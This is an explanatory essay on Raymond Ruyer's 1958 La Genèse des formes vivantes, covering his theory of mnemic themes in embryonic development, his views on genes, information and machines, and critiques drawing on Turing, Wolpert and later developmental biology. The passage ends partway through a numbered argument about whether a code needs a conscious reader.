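# Raymond Ruyer's La Genèse des formes vivantes (1958) on embryos, genetic information and machines

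## What is La Genèse des formes vivantes, and what problem does it address?

*La Genèse des formes vivantes* (*The Genesis of Living Forms*) is a 1958 book by the French philosopher Raymond Ruyer about how living things take shape. Its central case is embryogenesis, the development of a fertilised egg into an organism with differentiated organs. Ruyer argues that an embryo forms itself by following mnemic themes, his name for non-material memories of the form of a species. He holds that genes and chemical signals prompt this development but do not contain a plan of it, and he denies that any machine forms itself in this way.

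### From mechanism to embryology

Ruyer (1902–1987) grew up in the Vosges, trained at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and spent almost all his working life in Nancy. He became professor of philosophy there in 1947 and, according to *Raymond Ruyer and the Metaphysics of Absolute Forms* (Smith, 2017), turned down an offer from the Sorbonne. He later attacked mechanism, the view that everything in nature reduces to parts in space acting on their neighbours, but his doctoral thesis of 1930 defended a version of it. *Comment Ruyer est devenu Ruyer* (Fruteau de Laclos, 2017) shows that he took Einstein's relativity as his model and regarded consciousness as only an inner replica of structures already in the world.

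By 1937 he had reversed this view. He now held that a brain is what a consciousness looks like to an outside observer, and that every real structure has an inner side of this kind. Vaillant (2021), in *Raymond Ruyer, l’impatience métaphysique*, points out the problem that a brick would then have a subjectivity too. To avoid this, Ruyer separated true individuals (atoms, cells, animals) from aggregates such as a mountain, and from machines, which owe their organisation to whoever built them.

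German forces captured Ruyer in 1940 and held him in Oflag XVII-A, a camp in Austria where the French officers ran a makeshift university. There he took lessons from a fellow prisoner, Étienne Wolff, an experimental embryologist who studied malformed embryos and later held a chair at the Collège de France. Fruteau de Laclos shows that Ruyer had turned towards biology before he met Wolff in the camp. He lectured on "the psychological and the vital" in November 1938, and in 1939 he was already arguing that a living form directs its parts as a musical theme directs the notes of a melody. Wolff's lessons gave him more examples from embryology to support a view of life he had already largely settled.

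Ruyer wrote three books in the camp. The most ambitious, *Néo-finalisme*, came out in 1952 and argues that purposive activity occurs throughout nature, from molecules to people. *La cybernétique et l'origine de l'information* (1954) argues that machines pass information on but cannot originate it. *Néo-finalisme* had covered the embryo in a chapter it shared with the brain, and the 1958 book builds a whole argument around the embryo.

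### The same cat

The publisher's summary of *The Genesis of Living Forms*, on the bookseller Better Read's page, introduces the book by asking what makes a cat the same cat as it grows from a fertilised egg into an adult. The puzzle resembles the old one about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, one by one. The ship is the easier case because its plan stays the same, with the keel and mast where they always were. A fertilised egg has no spine, liver or whiskers, so the cat has to change its plan as well as its matter, and stay alive the whole time.

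Continuity is not enough, because a burning candle also passes from one stage to the next without a gap. Reynolds and Roffe, in *Captivated by life*, cite page 48 of the English translation for Ruyer's contrast between a wick, which burns down until it is spent, and a living being, which keeps remaking itself.

Another answer is that the cat is already in the egg from the start. Vaillant explains why philosophers who followed Descartes in treating the body as a machine had a reason to say this. A machine works only once all its parts are in place, so its operation cannot explain how it was built. Some Cartesians concluded that each germ already held a complete organism in miniature, with the germs of later generations nested inside it. By Ruyer's time no embryologist believed in these miniatures, but embryologists still faced the original problem of explaining what makes one egg develop into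 a cat and another into a newt.

For Ruyer, what persists is the being's continual activity of maintaining its characteristic form. He applied this idea beyond embryos, and the publisher's summary applies it to beings from carbon atoms to embryologists.

### Formation and functioning

The whole book depends on a distinction that Ruyer had drawn in *Néo-finalisme*. *Functioning* is the running of a structure that is already assembled, as when a clock ticks. *Formation* is the activity by which a being makes or remakes its own structure. The two are separate in a clock, which runs only after the clockmaker has finished it. But a living being, Ruyer wrote in 1952, is never "fully assembled". Smith notes that Ruyer took the same view of the atom, which he described as an incessant activity rather than a small mechanism.

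The opening pages of the 1958 book illustrate this with examples from anatomy, in passages (pp. 9–10) that Reynolds and Roffe quote. The lungs and the pulmonary artery form before they work, while the heart and the umbilical artery work as they form. Even an adult hand still "imperceptibly repairs itself". Its nails grow, and it remains a hand while molecules constantly pass through it.

Lungs form before they breathe, so use does not explain how they are first constructed. The heart has no moment when construction stops and operation begins, and in the hand construction never stops. Reynolds and Roffe read these examples as an attack on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who had assigned formation, functioning and repair to separate planes. In *Néo-finalisme* Ruyer called that division pointless because a plant goes on growing while it functions. A single organ therefore both forms and functions,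 so formation and functioning are not successive periods of a life, and organs cannot be sorted between them.

This shows that formation and functioning overlap in a body but not in a clock. It doesn't yet show that formation is anything other than mechanism on a smaller scale. A nail grows because cells at its root divide and harden, and a mechanist will describe that as machinery at work. In Vaillant's account, Ruyer grants that much of adult physiology is mechanical, but asks how the machinery first developed from the egg, since its structures had to form before anything could run on them.

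Ruyer counts only individuals, such as molecules, cells and embryos, as forming themselves. Clouds, crowds and soap bubbles have shapes, but he considers them collections, which the statistics of their members explain well enough. Smith reports that *Néo-finalisme* even classes an elephant with the microscopic beings, while excluding a soap bubble. The 1958 book keeps this distinction between individuals and collections.

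### Embryology and genetics in 1958

By 1958, embryologists had been studying how embryos recover from damage for almost seventy years. In 1891 Hans Driesch shook apart the two cells of a sea-urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. A machine cut in half does not become two complete machines, and Driesch eventually became a vitalist, convinced that life needs a principle beyond physics and chemistry. Hans Spemann later moved pieces of tissue around in newt embryos. Tano Posteraro, in ODI Philosophy's *Raymond Ruyer (1902–1987) French Philosopher*, reports the general result that cells moved early enough develop to suit their new position, while cells moved later develop as they would have in their old one.

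In 1924, an experiment by Spemann and Hilde Mangold set the terms for the next generation. They took a small piece from the upper lip of the opening through which cells move inside a young newt embryo, and grafted it onto the opposite side of another embryo. A second body axis grew there, and in the best cases it was almost a conjoined twin. The donor belonged to a pale species and the host to a dark one, so they could tell which embryo's cells had formed each part. Much of the second nervous system came from host cells that would otherwise have become skin, so the graft had induced neighbouring host cells to form nervous tissue. Embryologists came to call a tissue or substance that has this effect an inductor. They called the neighbouring tissue's readiness to respond *competence*, and it lasts only for a limited time.

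In the 1930s, experimenters found that inducing tissue still worked after they had killed it, and that a range of unrelated chemicals, including the dye methylene blue, could also induce. Nobody had isolated the natural substance by 1958. Many biologists found all this discouraging, because a cause that almost anything can replace explains very little, but it encouraged Ruyer. As Vaillant puts his reasoning, when a simple chemical sets off the making of an organ, the response contains far more than the signal, so finding the chemical counts against reductionism. This inference is hasty, because a response richer than its trigger shows that the rest comes from the responding tissue, but leaves open whether the tissue supplies it by chemistry or by memory.

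La Genèse des formes vivantes appeared in 1958, five years after James Watson and Francis Crick described the double helix of DNA. The structure immediately suggested how a gene could be copied, since each strand determines the sequence of the other, but it was much less clear how a gene could specify anything. DNA has four kinds of base, and proteins have twenty kinds of amino acid. Pairs of bases give only sixteen combinations and triplets give sixty-four, so triplets seemed likely to code for amino acids, but in 1958 no one could match a single triplet to its amino acid. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei made the first match in 1961, the same year François Jacob and Jacques Monod published their account of how bacteria switch genes on and off. Until then, biologists had no worked example of how cells with the same genes, such as liver and skin cells, could turn out so different.

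None of this seems to appear in Ruyer's book. Reynolds and Roffe report that it never refers to DNA, and add that DNA became a full part of French research programmes and university courses only in the 1970s. They describe the biology behind these works as earlier than the double helix, which is true of *Néo-finalisme* but not strictly true of *La Genèse*, published five years after the discovery. French intellectual habits probably contributed to the omission. *The Genesis of Living Forms, Neofinalism [Book Review]* (2022), in the journal *Common Knowledge*, places Ruyer in a national tradition that finds Lamarck neglected and Darwin overrated. Geneticists knew the gene he argued about by what went wrong when it mutated, and could not yet read its sequence.

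The word "information" had meanwhile acquired a technical sense. In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon proposed to measure a message by how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, a quantity now called Shannon information. If a message had probability *p* of being the one sent, it carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. A message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities therefore carries 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. The calculation ignores meaning, so the message carries 3 bits whether it names the winner of a horse race or the ward of a hospital that is on fire. Engineers wanted such a measure because a telephone line has to carry any message equally well, whether or not it makes sense. Ruyer's quarrel with cybernetics, the new science of control and communication in animals and machines, centred on the meaning that this measure leaves out.

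### Plan and publication

The book has an introduction and twelve chapters. The first four cover "Verticalism and Thematism", the passage from molecule to organism, what Ruyer calls internal reproduction, and the division and "socialisation" of development. The next four contain most of the argument about embryos and machines. Chapter 5, "Signals-Stimuli", is about stimuli that trigger a response the receiver can already produce, without determining its details. Chapter 6, "Competence", takes its title from embryology. Chapter 7 covers autonomous procedures and regulated behaviour. Chapter 8, "Open Formations and Markovian Jargon", introduces the Markov chain, a random sequence in which the chances for the next step depend only on the present state. Shannon had used such chains to generate strings of letters that look like English but mean nothing. Chapters 9 to 11 cover "crossword" formations,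 the relation between spectacle and spectator, and a classification of forms into three kinds. Chapter 12 is titled "The Philosophy of Morphogenesis".

Flammarion published *La Genèse des formes vivantes* in Paris in 1958, at 267 pages with figures and priced at 775 francs, according to the French national library's (BnF) record for the book. An Italian translation followed in 1966, according to Monoskop's *Raymond Ruyer*. Rowman & Littlefield International published the English translation, by Jon Roffe and Nicholas B. de Weydenthal, in October 2019. The book's best-known reader was the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who, Smith notes, often referred to it and to *Néo-finalisme*.

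## How does an embryo take shape, according to Ruyer?

In Ruyer's account, an organ forms in four steps. A region of embryonic tissue is competent, or able to respond to an inductor, for a time. An inductor reaches the region and acts as a signal, which evokes a mnemic (memory-based) theme such as "eye" or "foot". The tissue then improvises an organ on that theme, much as a musician does on a tune.

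Ruyer's fullest statement of this account appears in *There Is No Subconscious*, an extract from an unpublished manuscript that the journal *Diogenes* printed in 1988, the year after his death. The passages that scholars quote from *La Genèse* (1958) are much briefer but agree with it on the main points.

### From prompt to organ

Ruyer took his stages of development from embryologists. As Posteraro explains at ODI Philosophy, a young region has only a *presumptive* fate, meaning that embryologists can predict it will become a foot if nobody moves it. The next stage is *determination*, after which grafted tissue in Spemann's experiments no longer adapted to a new site. The last is visible *differentiation*. Over these stages, the theme narrows from "foot" to "left foot" to this particular left foot.

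Ruyer compares the inductor to a theatre prompter, and the tissue to a child asked to recite a poem. The request determines which poem the child recites, but it teaches the child nothing. He also imagines an invisible extraterrestrial who experiments on human brains and finds that a few milligrams of vanillin can call up a mass of childhood memories, although the vanillin contains none. For Ruyer, this explains why a common chemical can stand in for a natural inductor.

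His best evidence is a set of grafts between frogs and newts. A newt larva has balancers, a pair of thin rods that prop up its head, while a frog tadpole has suckers. Experimenters moved frog tissue whose fate was not yet determined onto the head of a newt embryo, where it grew suckers and the jagged teeth of a frog. Newt tissue on a frog's head grew balancers. The graft therefore made the kind of organ called for by its new site, but in the way typical of its own species. In Ruyer's terms, the host's inductors command "Form adhesive organs" and leave the rest to the graft's memory.

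A newt has no sucker, so the plan for one can't have come from the host. But the frog cells carried their own chromosomes, which could have supplied it.

### Trigger and signal

Reynolds and Roffe report that the 1958 book lists six "forms of efficacity", or ways one thing can bring about another. The list starts with physical pushing, such as pumping up a bicycle tyre, and ends with the deliberate use of signs in human language. They place the key difference between the fourth form, where a stimulus works as a trigger, and the fifth, where it works as a signal.

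A pump does the work itself by forcing air into the tyre. A trigger only releases what is already there. The mouse that sets off a mousetrap supplies neither the force of the spring nor the path of the bar. A signal is also a small stimulus that releases what is already there, but it differs from a trigger in its receiver. A mousetrap snaps the same way whatever touches it, because its maker built in only one response. For Ruyer, a signal calls on a receiver to do something it knows how to do, and the receiver adapts its performance to the circumstances.

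The rest of Ruyer's theory depends on whether inductors are triggers or signals. If they are triggers, the embryo is a mechanism ready to be set off, and embryologists should study its parts. But if they are signals, an activity responds to them, and their chemistry reveals little about that activity.

Ruyer had earlier made this distinction less firmly. According to ODI Philosophy, he wrote in *Néo-finalisme* that chemical organisers could count as "triggers or, rather, as invokers" of themes. The 1958 book separates the two in its list, and it also applies the idea of a signal to behaviour. On page 156, in a passage quoted by Reynolds and Roffe, Ruyer discusses mammals that mark a territory with urine and then steer by the marks. He argues that because the animal makes its own stimuli, its behaviour as a whole can't be a sum of reactions to them. He likens the urine mark to an inductor,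 and takes this to confirm that inductors are "organic signals" serving a total plan.

The dye methylene blue can replace a natural inductor, just as a pencil can set off a mousetrap in place of a mouse, so the substitution does not help to decide between the two. Ruyer turns to grafting for the cases he needs, in which tissue adjusts what it makes to its location.

### A paw that becomes a tail

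Ruyer claims that an experimenter can change the destination of a group of cells "practically at will" (p. 158). Cells that would have become a paw can be made to form a tail, and vice versa. On his account, cells whose presumptive fate is a paw are still competent to form a tail. When the experimenter moves them to the tail region, signals there evoke the theme "tail", and the cells improvise a tail that fits its new surroundings.

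Reynolds and Roffe call these grafts famous but name no experimenter. The closest match is work on adult newts rather than embryos. A newt that loses a leg or its tail grows a bud of unspecialised cells, called a blastema, which develops into the missing part. In 1927 the Austrian biologist Paul Weiss transplanted young tail buds to the site of a forelimb and reported that they formed limbs. Stocum (1996) reviews such transplants from the 1920s to the 1960s, in which experimenters exchanged undifferentiated buds between the forelimbs and hindlimbs of adult newts and salamanders and reported that the buds developed to suit their new location. The experiments suggested that the bud had no pattern of its own and received one from neighbouring tissue.

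Stocum himself starts from the opposite principle, that the bud is a self-organising system. In the older experiments, unless the experimenter marked the graft's cells, a limb at the new site may have grown from host cells that replaced the graft. The frog and newt grafts are safer evidence, because a sucker on a newt can only have come from the frog. "Practically at will" is also too strong, since Ruyer's own account allows the change only before determination.

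### A theme outside space

Ruyer writes that living activity follows "a theme which is not given in space" (1958, pp. 38–39, quoted in Dahiya, 2025, *Viral Memory and the Philosophy of Morphogenesis*). He thus rules out reading his theory as only a colourful description of chemistry.

One of his reasons, in the late essay, is that determination is invisible. Once a tissue's fate has changed, the tissue looks the same for a short time, and only a transplant reveals the change. Ruyer compares this moment to an experience of the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had the decisive idea for a theory as he stepped onto a streetcar. He had no pencil or paper, and the idea came before any formula. Something has likewise settled that the tissue will become an eye, and Ruyer suggests that it must lie outside ordinary space.

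An obvious explanation is that something in the cells set a region's fate before its shape changed, but the instruments of the time could not detect it. Ruyer expected this explanation and called it an act of faith in molecules that nobody had found. It was right on this point, since biologists can now often detect a region's fate from the genes its cells have switched on, before its shape changes.

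His other main reason concerns coordination. An eye contains a great many cells, each in contact only with what is near it. Biologists reply that the cells exchange signals, but Ruyer answers that any signalling system follows an overall scheme, which itself needs explaining. Looking for a melody in a piano's hammers and strings, and then in the pianist's nerves, would be the same mistake. This is a better argument, because biologists can't answer it just by discovering more molecules. They would have to show that local events can produce a global form.

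In Ruyer's account, the theme still needs a *pied-à-terre* in matter, a small physical foothold such as an egg, where it stays ready like the pilot light of a gas heater. If an accident destroys the foothold, the theme can no longer enter space. Ruyer insists that the foothold doesn't *contain* the theme, but the facts he gives fit a container equally well. The form is lost when the egg is destroyed, and frog cells moved to a newt keep the frog's way of making organs.

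In the book, Ruyer calls this view *verticalism*, which Dahiya defines as thematic, formative activity. A theme enters space from another direction, "perpendicular" to it in the wording of the late essay, whereas things like dominoes in a row act edge to edge, each on the next. Ruyer wrote in 1958 that verticalism is as basic to chemistry as to biology, so he doesn't have to explain how a vital force entered dead matter. He admits, in a passage that Dahiya quotes, that this makes every atom as "alive" as a virus.

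### Why formation counts as conscious

Because a theme has to be present to whatever follows it, Ruyer concludes that forming is a kind of consciousness. He calls it *primary consciousness*, an organism's direct possession of its own form. Sauvagnargues (2025), in *The Organizing Dynamism and Its Egg*, traces one of his arguments for it to page 147 of the 1958 book, where he notes that every embryologist is a former embryo. Before Descartes could write "I think", the embryo that became Descartes had to build a brain without having one to guide it. Ruyer infers that consciousness can't be a product of the brain.

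Ruyer uses the visual field to help readers imagine this. A person sees the whole field at once, without a second eye inside the head to look at it, and sees no edge around it. Ruyer uses the term *absolute surface* for something extended that is present to itself in this way, without an outside viewpoint. When the person shuts both eyes, the field goes dark, but darkness is still a kind of vision. Ruyer thinks a young embryo has a "dark" consciousness of this sort, through which it is aware only of its own form.

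Ruyer thinks the embryo looks like an automaton because it is so absorbed in what it is doing. He recalls an anecdote about the astronomer François Arago, who went on writing equations on the black wall of a carriage as if it were a blackboard. Ruyer thinks the same absorption explains why a graft carefully builds a second body axis on another embryo's belly, an absurd place for one.

Ruyer's argument from the embryo shows that building a brain doesn't require a brain. To show that the builder is conscious, he would also have to rule out an unconscious builder, which is the point in dispute. He gets to this conclusion by defining consciousness as "the active unity of behaviour or perception" rather than passive knowledge (1958, p. 160, quoted by Reynolds and Roffe). Under this definition, an embryo that acts as a unit is conscious. The definition leaves open whether an embryo feels anything,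 although the comparison with vision, which people do feel, makes it easy to assume that it does.

### Pattern without a theme

Physical processes also make forms. Fagot-Largeault (2008) points out that galaxies took shape long before there was life on Earth, and that the Scottish biologist D'Arcy Thompson showed how physical constraints shape living things. Ruyer could dismiss a galaxy as a mere collection, but a physical mechanism for pattern in the embryo itself is harder to dismiss. The British mathematician Alan Turing had proposed one in a 1952 publication, six years before *La Genèse*.

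Turing's paper, *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, considers chemicals that react with one another and diffuse through tissue. In the simplest case, an activator promotes both itself and an inhibitor, the inhibitor suppresses both, and the inhibitor spreads faster. Suppose that chance raises the activator slightly at one point. It makes more of itself there, and more inhibitor as well. The inhibitor runs ahead into the surrounding tissue and holds the activator down, so the next peak can form only some distance away. A small example shows the effect. Let *u* and *v* be the departures of activator and inhibitor from an even mixture:

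∂*u*/∂*t* = *u* − *v* + ∇²*u*

∂*v*/∂*t* = 3*u* − 2*v* + 10∇²*v*

The ∇² terms stand for diffusion, and the 10 means that the inhibitor diffuses ten times as fast as the activator. Diffusion makes ripples between about 8 and 16 units long grow, while longer and shorter ones fade. Without it, any small disturbance dies away and the mixture becomes even again. In a full model, further terms limit the growth and can leave steady spots or stripes. No term in the equations describes a stripe, and each point is affected only by what is next to it.

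This answers Ruyer's claim that blind local events could produce a global form only by magic. Such models can also be robust. Lecuit's (2024) lecture slides on biological form include the general result that many combinations of parameter values give the same form, so a constant outcome doesn't need a constant cause. But the simple mechanism can't do everything embryos do. Its chemistry fixes the distance between stripes, so half the tissue gets about half the stripes, whereas half of Driesch's sea-urchin embryo made a whole larva.

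The biologist Lewis Wolpert took up that problem in 1969 with the idea of *positional information*. Suppose a row of cells has a substance produced at one end and destroyed at the other, so that its concentration falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. Cells where it exceeds two-thirds turn blue, cells where it is below one-third turn red, and those between turn white, forming a French flag. If the row is cut in half and the two ends of the half again produce and destroy the substance, the concentration falls twice as steeply and the cells make a complete flag at half the size. Each cell responds only to the concentration at its own position, without an overview of the row. Wolpert spoke at a 2001 meeting that Weydert (2004) describes as a triumph of "mechanistic teleology" over the vitalism still detectable in Spemann.

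Wolpert's model nevertheless keeps Ruyer's distinction between the prompter and the poem, with a physical signal in place of the prompter. The same gradient would produce a different flag in cells that responded to it differently, because the gradient is not a picture of a flag. In 1957 John Saunders and colleagues had already shown something similar in chicks. They moved tissue that would have become thigh to the tip of a wing bud, where it formed toes. The new position made the tissue form the tip of a limb, but the tissue's origin made it form part of a leg.

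Experiments on planarians, small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece, come closer to Ruyer's idea of memory. In 2017 Fallon Durant, Michael Levin and colleagues cut off the heads and tails of planarians and soaked the middle pieces in octanol, a chemical that blocks the channels through which neighbouring cells exchange charged particles. About a quarter of the pieces grew a head at each end. Most of the others grew into worms that looked normal. Weeks later the researchers cut those normal-looking worms again, this time in plain water, and about a quarter grew two heads. The researchers had not altered the worms' genes, but the pattern of voltage across the worms' bodies differed from that of untreated worms.

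Ruyer would have recognised much of this. A brief, unspecific stimulus changed what the whole body would later build without visibly changing its anatomy, and the effect lasted after the stimulus ended. The voltage pattern seems to trigger the growth of a head without specifying how to make one. But this memory is a physical state of the tissue, which researchers can image with dyes and alter with drugs.

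He could reply that the drug disturbed only the theme's foothold, that "head" is an old theme which the worm now follows at both ends, and that he allowed themes to be inventive as well as mnemic. He would find it harder to explain why the normal-looking worms had a lasting chance of about one in four of growing a second head. One would expect this of an unstable physical network, but the idea of a species' memory gives no reason to expect it.

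### The fox and the lichen

Ruyer's embryo is conscious only of its own form, whereas an adult animal also perceives things outside itself, as when a rabbit sees a fox. Reynolds and Roffe take up an objection from the French philosopher Renaud Barbaras, who asks whether a consciousness that consists in having a form could ever become consciousness *of* something else. In *Néo-finalisme*, Ruyer explains sensory consciousness as the primary consciousness of the brain's cortex, which outside stimuli keep reshaping. Reynolds and Roffe doubt that this is enough, and think his account leaves out the world that the senses should reveal. They add that he ends up oddly close to Martin Heidegger, who had called animals "poor in world".

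The late essay allows a fuller reply. It argues that all consciousness is consciousness of some form, and that an image of an outside object is only one special case. The image on the cortex works as an inductor does in the embryo, by evoking themes such as "obstacle" or "danger". This improves the account by connecting seeing with what the animal does next. But Ruyer also writes that the scene before a painter, including the hands and canvas, is really inside the painter's head. If the fox that the rabbit sees is in the rabbit's head, something has to explain why the rabbit runs from the real fox. The obvious explanation is the chain of physical causes from fox to eye to cortex, but Ruyer's theory gives such causes a very small role.

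Sauvagnargues admires Ruyer for detaching consciousness from the human subject, but objects to the way his themes rule their matter. She points out that in his 1954 book, consciousness *forces* its auxiliary mechanisms to serve its own ends. Ruyer also compares the future human occupation of the planets to a lichen taking over an old wall in that book. She considers this a colonial picture of life and a poor account of lichens, because a lichen is an alliance between an alga and a fungus in which neither controls the other.

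The 1958 book contains a partial answer. In a passage that Dahiya quotes, Ruyer warns against imagining a disembodied intention that makes use of molecules. He offers instead the image of people passing buckets of water along a chain to a fire. Each attends to the next person, an awareness of the whole task includes them all, and they are ends as well as means. The late essay similarly describes a craftsman who divides into his apprentices rather than handing out work to them. Sauvagnargues herself quotes Ruyer's remark, on page 95 of the 1958 book, that living things everywhere hesitate between being an individual and being an individual's organ.

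These passages soften the charge of domination, but they don't explain the lichen. The people in the bucket chain already shared the goal of putting out the fire before they lined up. The fungus and the alga have separate ancestries, and in many lichens each new fungus has to meet an alga before the two can grow into a body that neither forms alone. If a mnemic theme is the memory of a species, it is hard to say which species' memory holds the theme for the lichen's body.

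## Why does Ruyer deny that genes contain the plan of a body?

Ruyer thought genes help an embryo develop much as tools and reminders help a builder. An embryo needs them, and a faulty one can spoil the result, but in his view they neither contain the body's form nor assemble the body. He argued this for about thirty years, during which biologists completely changed their idea of a gene.

*La Genèse* never mentions DNA, so its remarks about genes can't be a reply to the genetic code, which matches triplets of bases to amino acids. Reynolds and Roffe group four of Ruyer's arguments as reasons why DNA can't carry mnemic themes, but the arguments date from 1952, 1958, 1959 and the early 1980s. The latest argument comes from *L'embryogenèse du monde et le Dieu silencieux*, a manuscript that a publisher refused and that appeared only in 2013, according to Gagnon's *Le dernier état d'un finalisme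 contemporain* (2014). The late essay *There Is No Subconscious* comes from the same manuscript.

### The cat's liver

In *Néo-finalisme* (1952), Ruyer wrote that "even the most dogmatic geneticist" would not claim a one-to-one match between genes and the structures of an adult. Geneticists agreed, since many genes affect a person's height and a single gene can affect several organs. This rules out a blueprint, but genes could still contain instructions for building a body, because instructions can determine a result without matching it part for part. The British biologist Richard Dawkins later compared the genome to a recipe, in which no word corresponds to a particular crumb of the cake.

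Ruyer's argument is more precise in the 1958 book (p. 157). He grants that genes may explain why a liver is a cat's liver and not a human one, but denies that they explain why particular cells "will become a liver, or a tail, rather than a paw". He thinks this is especially clear in the first two, four or eight cells of an embryo. In the late essay, he reasons that a graft can become a different organ after an experimenter moves it, although its chromosomes stay the same, so the genetic code can't determine which organ it becomes.

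Identical genes can't explain a difference by themselves, but they can together with something else that differs. Jacob and Monod's example was the operon, a group of bacterial genes under a single switch. *Le matérialisme scientifique et/ou métaphysique de Jacques Monod* (Le Gall, 2017) dates its discovery to 1961. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes its enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. Without the sugar, a repressor protein binds to the DNA beside the enzyme genes and keeps the cell from copying them into RNA. When lactose enters, a derivative of it binds to the repressor, which changes shape and detaches, and the copying starts. Two bacteria with the same genes can therefore make different proteins because only one of them has been exposed to lactose.

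The first differences within an embryo arise in several ways. A fruit-fly mother deposits RNA for a protein called Bicoid at one end of the egg. The protein forms a gradient much like the one in Wolpert's French flag model, and different concentrations switch on different genes. In a mouse, the first eight cells are nearly alike, but soon some cells lie on the outside and mostly form the placenta, while those inside form the body. An uneven egg or a cell's position in a ball of cells can therefore produce the first differences, for which Ruyer thought a theme was necessary.

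Some genes, called homeotic genes, also determine which organ a group of cells becomes, though Ruyer says on page 157 that genes can't do this. Flies with certain mutations in one of them, *Antennapedia*, grow legs where their antennae should be. Ruyer could have known of such cases, because in 1915 the American geneticist Calvin Bridges found a mutant fly whose halteres, the small balancing knobs behind the wings, had partly turned into wings.

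In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on a gene for eye development in parts of fly larvae that would normally become legs, wings and antennae, and eyes grew there. The mouse version of the gene also worked, but the eyes were still fly eyes. This closely resembles the grafts in which frog tissue grew a frog's suckers on a newt. Ruyer would have recognised the mouse gene as a prompter. But the way a fly makes an eye depends on the fly's own genes. Genes therefore both prompt the eye and affect how it is made, so it is hard to say what the theme still explains.

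### The missing tool

In his 1959 essay on Henri Bergson and the Sphex, a hunting wasp, Ruyer discusses what geneticists may infer from their experiments. He accepts, in a passage that Reynolds and Roffe quote, that a missing or mutated gene can disturb development. A missing component or an altered tool can also disturb the construction of a house, he writes, but nobody concludes that the tool explains the construction.

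The inherited condition phenylketonuria is a good example of this. A child who has it lacks a working enzyme for breaking down phenylalanine, an amino acid that then builds up and damages the brain. One faulty gene can cause severe intellectual disability, but it would be absurd to say that the healthy gene contains a plan of intelligence. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the damage without changing the gene.

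Longo and Tendero reach a similar conclusion in *L'alphabet, la Machine et l'ADN* (2008) without appealing to memory or mind. They point out that genetic experiments are *differential*, meaning that the experimenter compares organisms that differ in a gene and looks for a difference in some trait. A positive result shows that the genetic difference contributes to the difference in the trait, but it doesn't establish a direct causal link from the gene to the trait.

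This is Ruyer's best argument about genes, and some molecular biologists would accept much of it. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger described chromosomes as "architect's plan and builder's craft in one". In an interview for Web of Stories, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner says this is wrong because chromosomes contain a description of the means of carrying out the plan, not the means themselves. Brenner and Ruyer therefore agree that genes don't build anything, but they disagree about whether genes contain the plan. A builder needs drawings as well as tools, and Ruyer compares genes to the tools without showing that they aren't drawings.

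The late essay gives genes a slightly larger role. Ruyer writes there that the egg, the theme's foothold in matter, offers "complete models of molecules" that the theme need not reinvent in every embryo. This is a fair description of genes, since many of them specify proteins. He regards these models as memory aids, something like a knot in a handkerchief. He also expects molecular genetics to be very useful in practice, perhaps by correcting hereditary defects, which on his view would mean repairing the theme's tools.

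### Two dances

The 1958 book uses the word "information" in a passage on bees (p. 76) that Reynolds and Roffe quote. A bee that finds food less than fifty metres from the hive dances in a circle when it returns, which indicates no direction. Ruyer follows the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in calling this round dance a signal-stimulus. When the food is farther away, the bee performs a waggle dance that indicates a direction, and the number of dances per minute shows the distance. Ruyer counts these as true signs and says that the message now has "informational content".

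He can't mean Shannon information, because on that measure the round dance carries some too. If the food was as likely as not to be near the hive, a round dance that settles the question carries 1 bit. What matters to Ruyer is apparently that details of the waggle dance stand for details of something else. (Later observers found that the difference between the dances is less sharp than he thought, since round dances often contain a rough indication of direction.)

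An inductor is like the bees' round dance, because it prompts tissue to make an organ without describing the organ. Genes, as biologists came to understand them, are more like the waggle dance, in which a change of angle sends the bees in a different direction by a fixed rule. When an RNA triplet changes from GAG to GUG, the cell also follows a fixed rule and inserts the amino acid valine instead of glutamic acid. One such change in the gene for haemoglobin causes sickle-cell disease, and Vernon Ingram had identified the altered amino acid by 1957, a year before Ruyer's book. By Ruyer's own standard, then, genes have informational content. But that content is the order of amino acids in a protein, and no triplet stands for a body part such as a paw.

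### Nightshirts and self-copying machines

Ruyer's essay *The Mystery of Reproduction and the Limits of Automatism* (1964) opens with a story from the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler sees the nightshirts of the couple next door drying on a line. A year later, a baby's shirt hangs beside them. A superficial onlooker might suppose that the two large shirts had produced the small one, and Butler thinks people make much the same mistake when they say that the parents' bodies made the baby. Ruyer warns that we risk taking "the machines for the machinists", especially in an organism, because the two are so closely connected there.

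The essay cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who had described how a machine could make another like itself. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it. If the description covers the whole machine, the constructor builds a second machine from it and the copier gives that machine its own copy of the description. Because the description is copied separately, it doesn't have to contain a description of itself, and the design avoids an infinite regress. Von Neumann also wanted to exclude trivial cases such as growing crystals, and *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, quotes his requirement that the process allow "inheritable mutations".

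Cells turned out to work in a similar way. As Rocha explains in lecture notes, ribosomes translate genes into proteins while enzymes called polymerases copy the DNA, and von Neumann had separated these two tasks before Watson and Crick described the double helix. This weakens Butler's comparison. Shirts can't sew, so somebody else must have made the small one, but Ruyer has to prove that an organism also needs a separate maker, and the comparison with shirts assumes that it does.

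### Does a code need a reader?

Ruyer makes a stronger argument in other writings of the mid-1960s. In *L'animal, l'homme, la fonction symbolique*, Ruyer (1964) imagines two people playing chess by telephone, each with a board at home. The calls are useless unless both players know how to use the code for the moves and understand the game. He adds that a telephone directory isn't erudite and the ink of a poem isn't poetic. In *La lecture et ses implications*, Ruyer (1966) makes a related point that translation machines match words against stored words, as the lock of a safe opens only to the right sequence of letters. The lock isn't reading, even if one can jokingly say that it recognises its key.

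Put together and applied to genes, the argument runs as follows:

1. A transmission is useless unless its users are competent in the code. This is Ruyer's premise, from the 1964 book.
2. Matching one structure with another is not reading. This is also Ruyer's, from the 1966 paper.
3. A true reader must have the text present as a whole in consciousness. If an inner eye had to scan it again, that eye would need another behind it, and so on without end. Ruyer argues this in 1966 too.
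4. Information therefore requires a consciousness at the ends of the system. This is a commentator's wording, from Gagnon (2013), in *Que reste-t-il de la théologie à l'âge électronique*.
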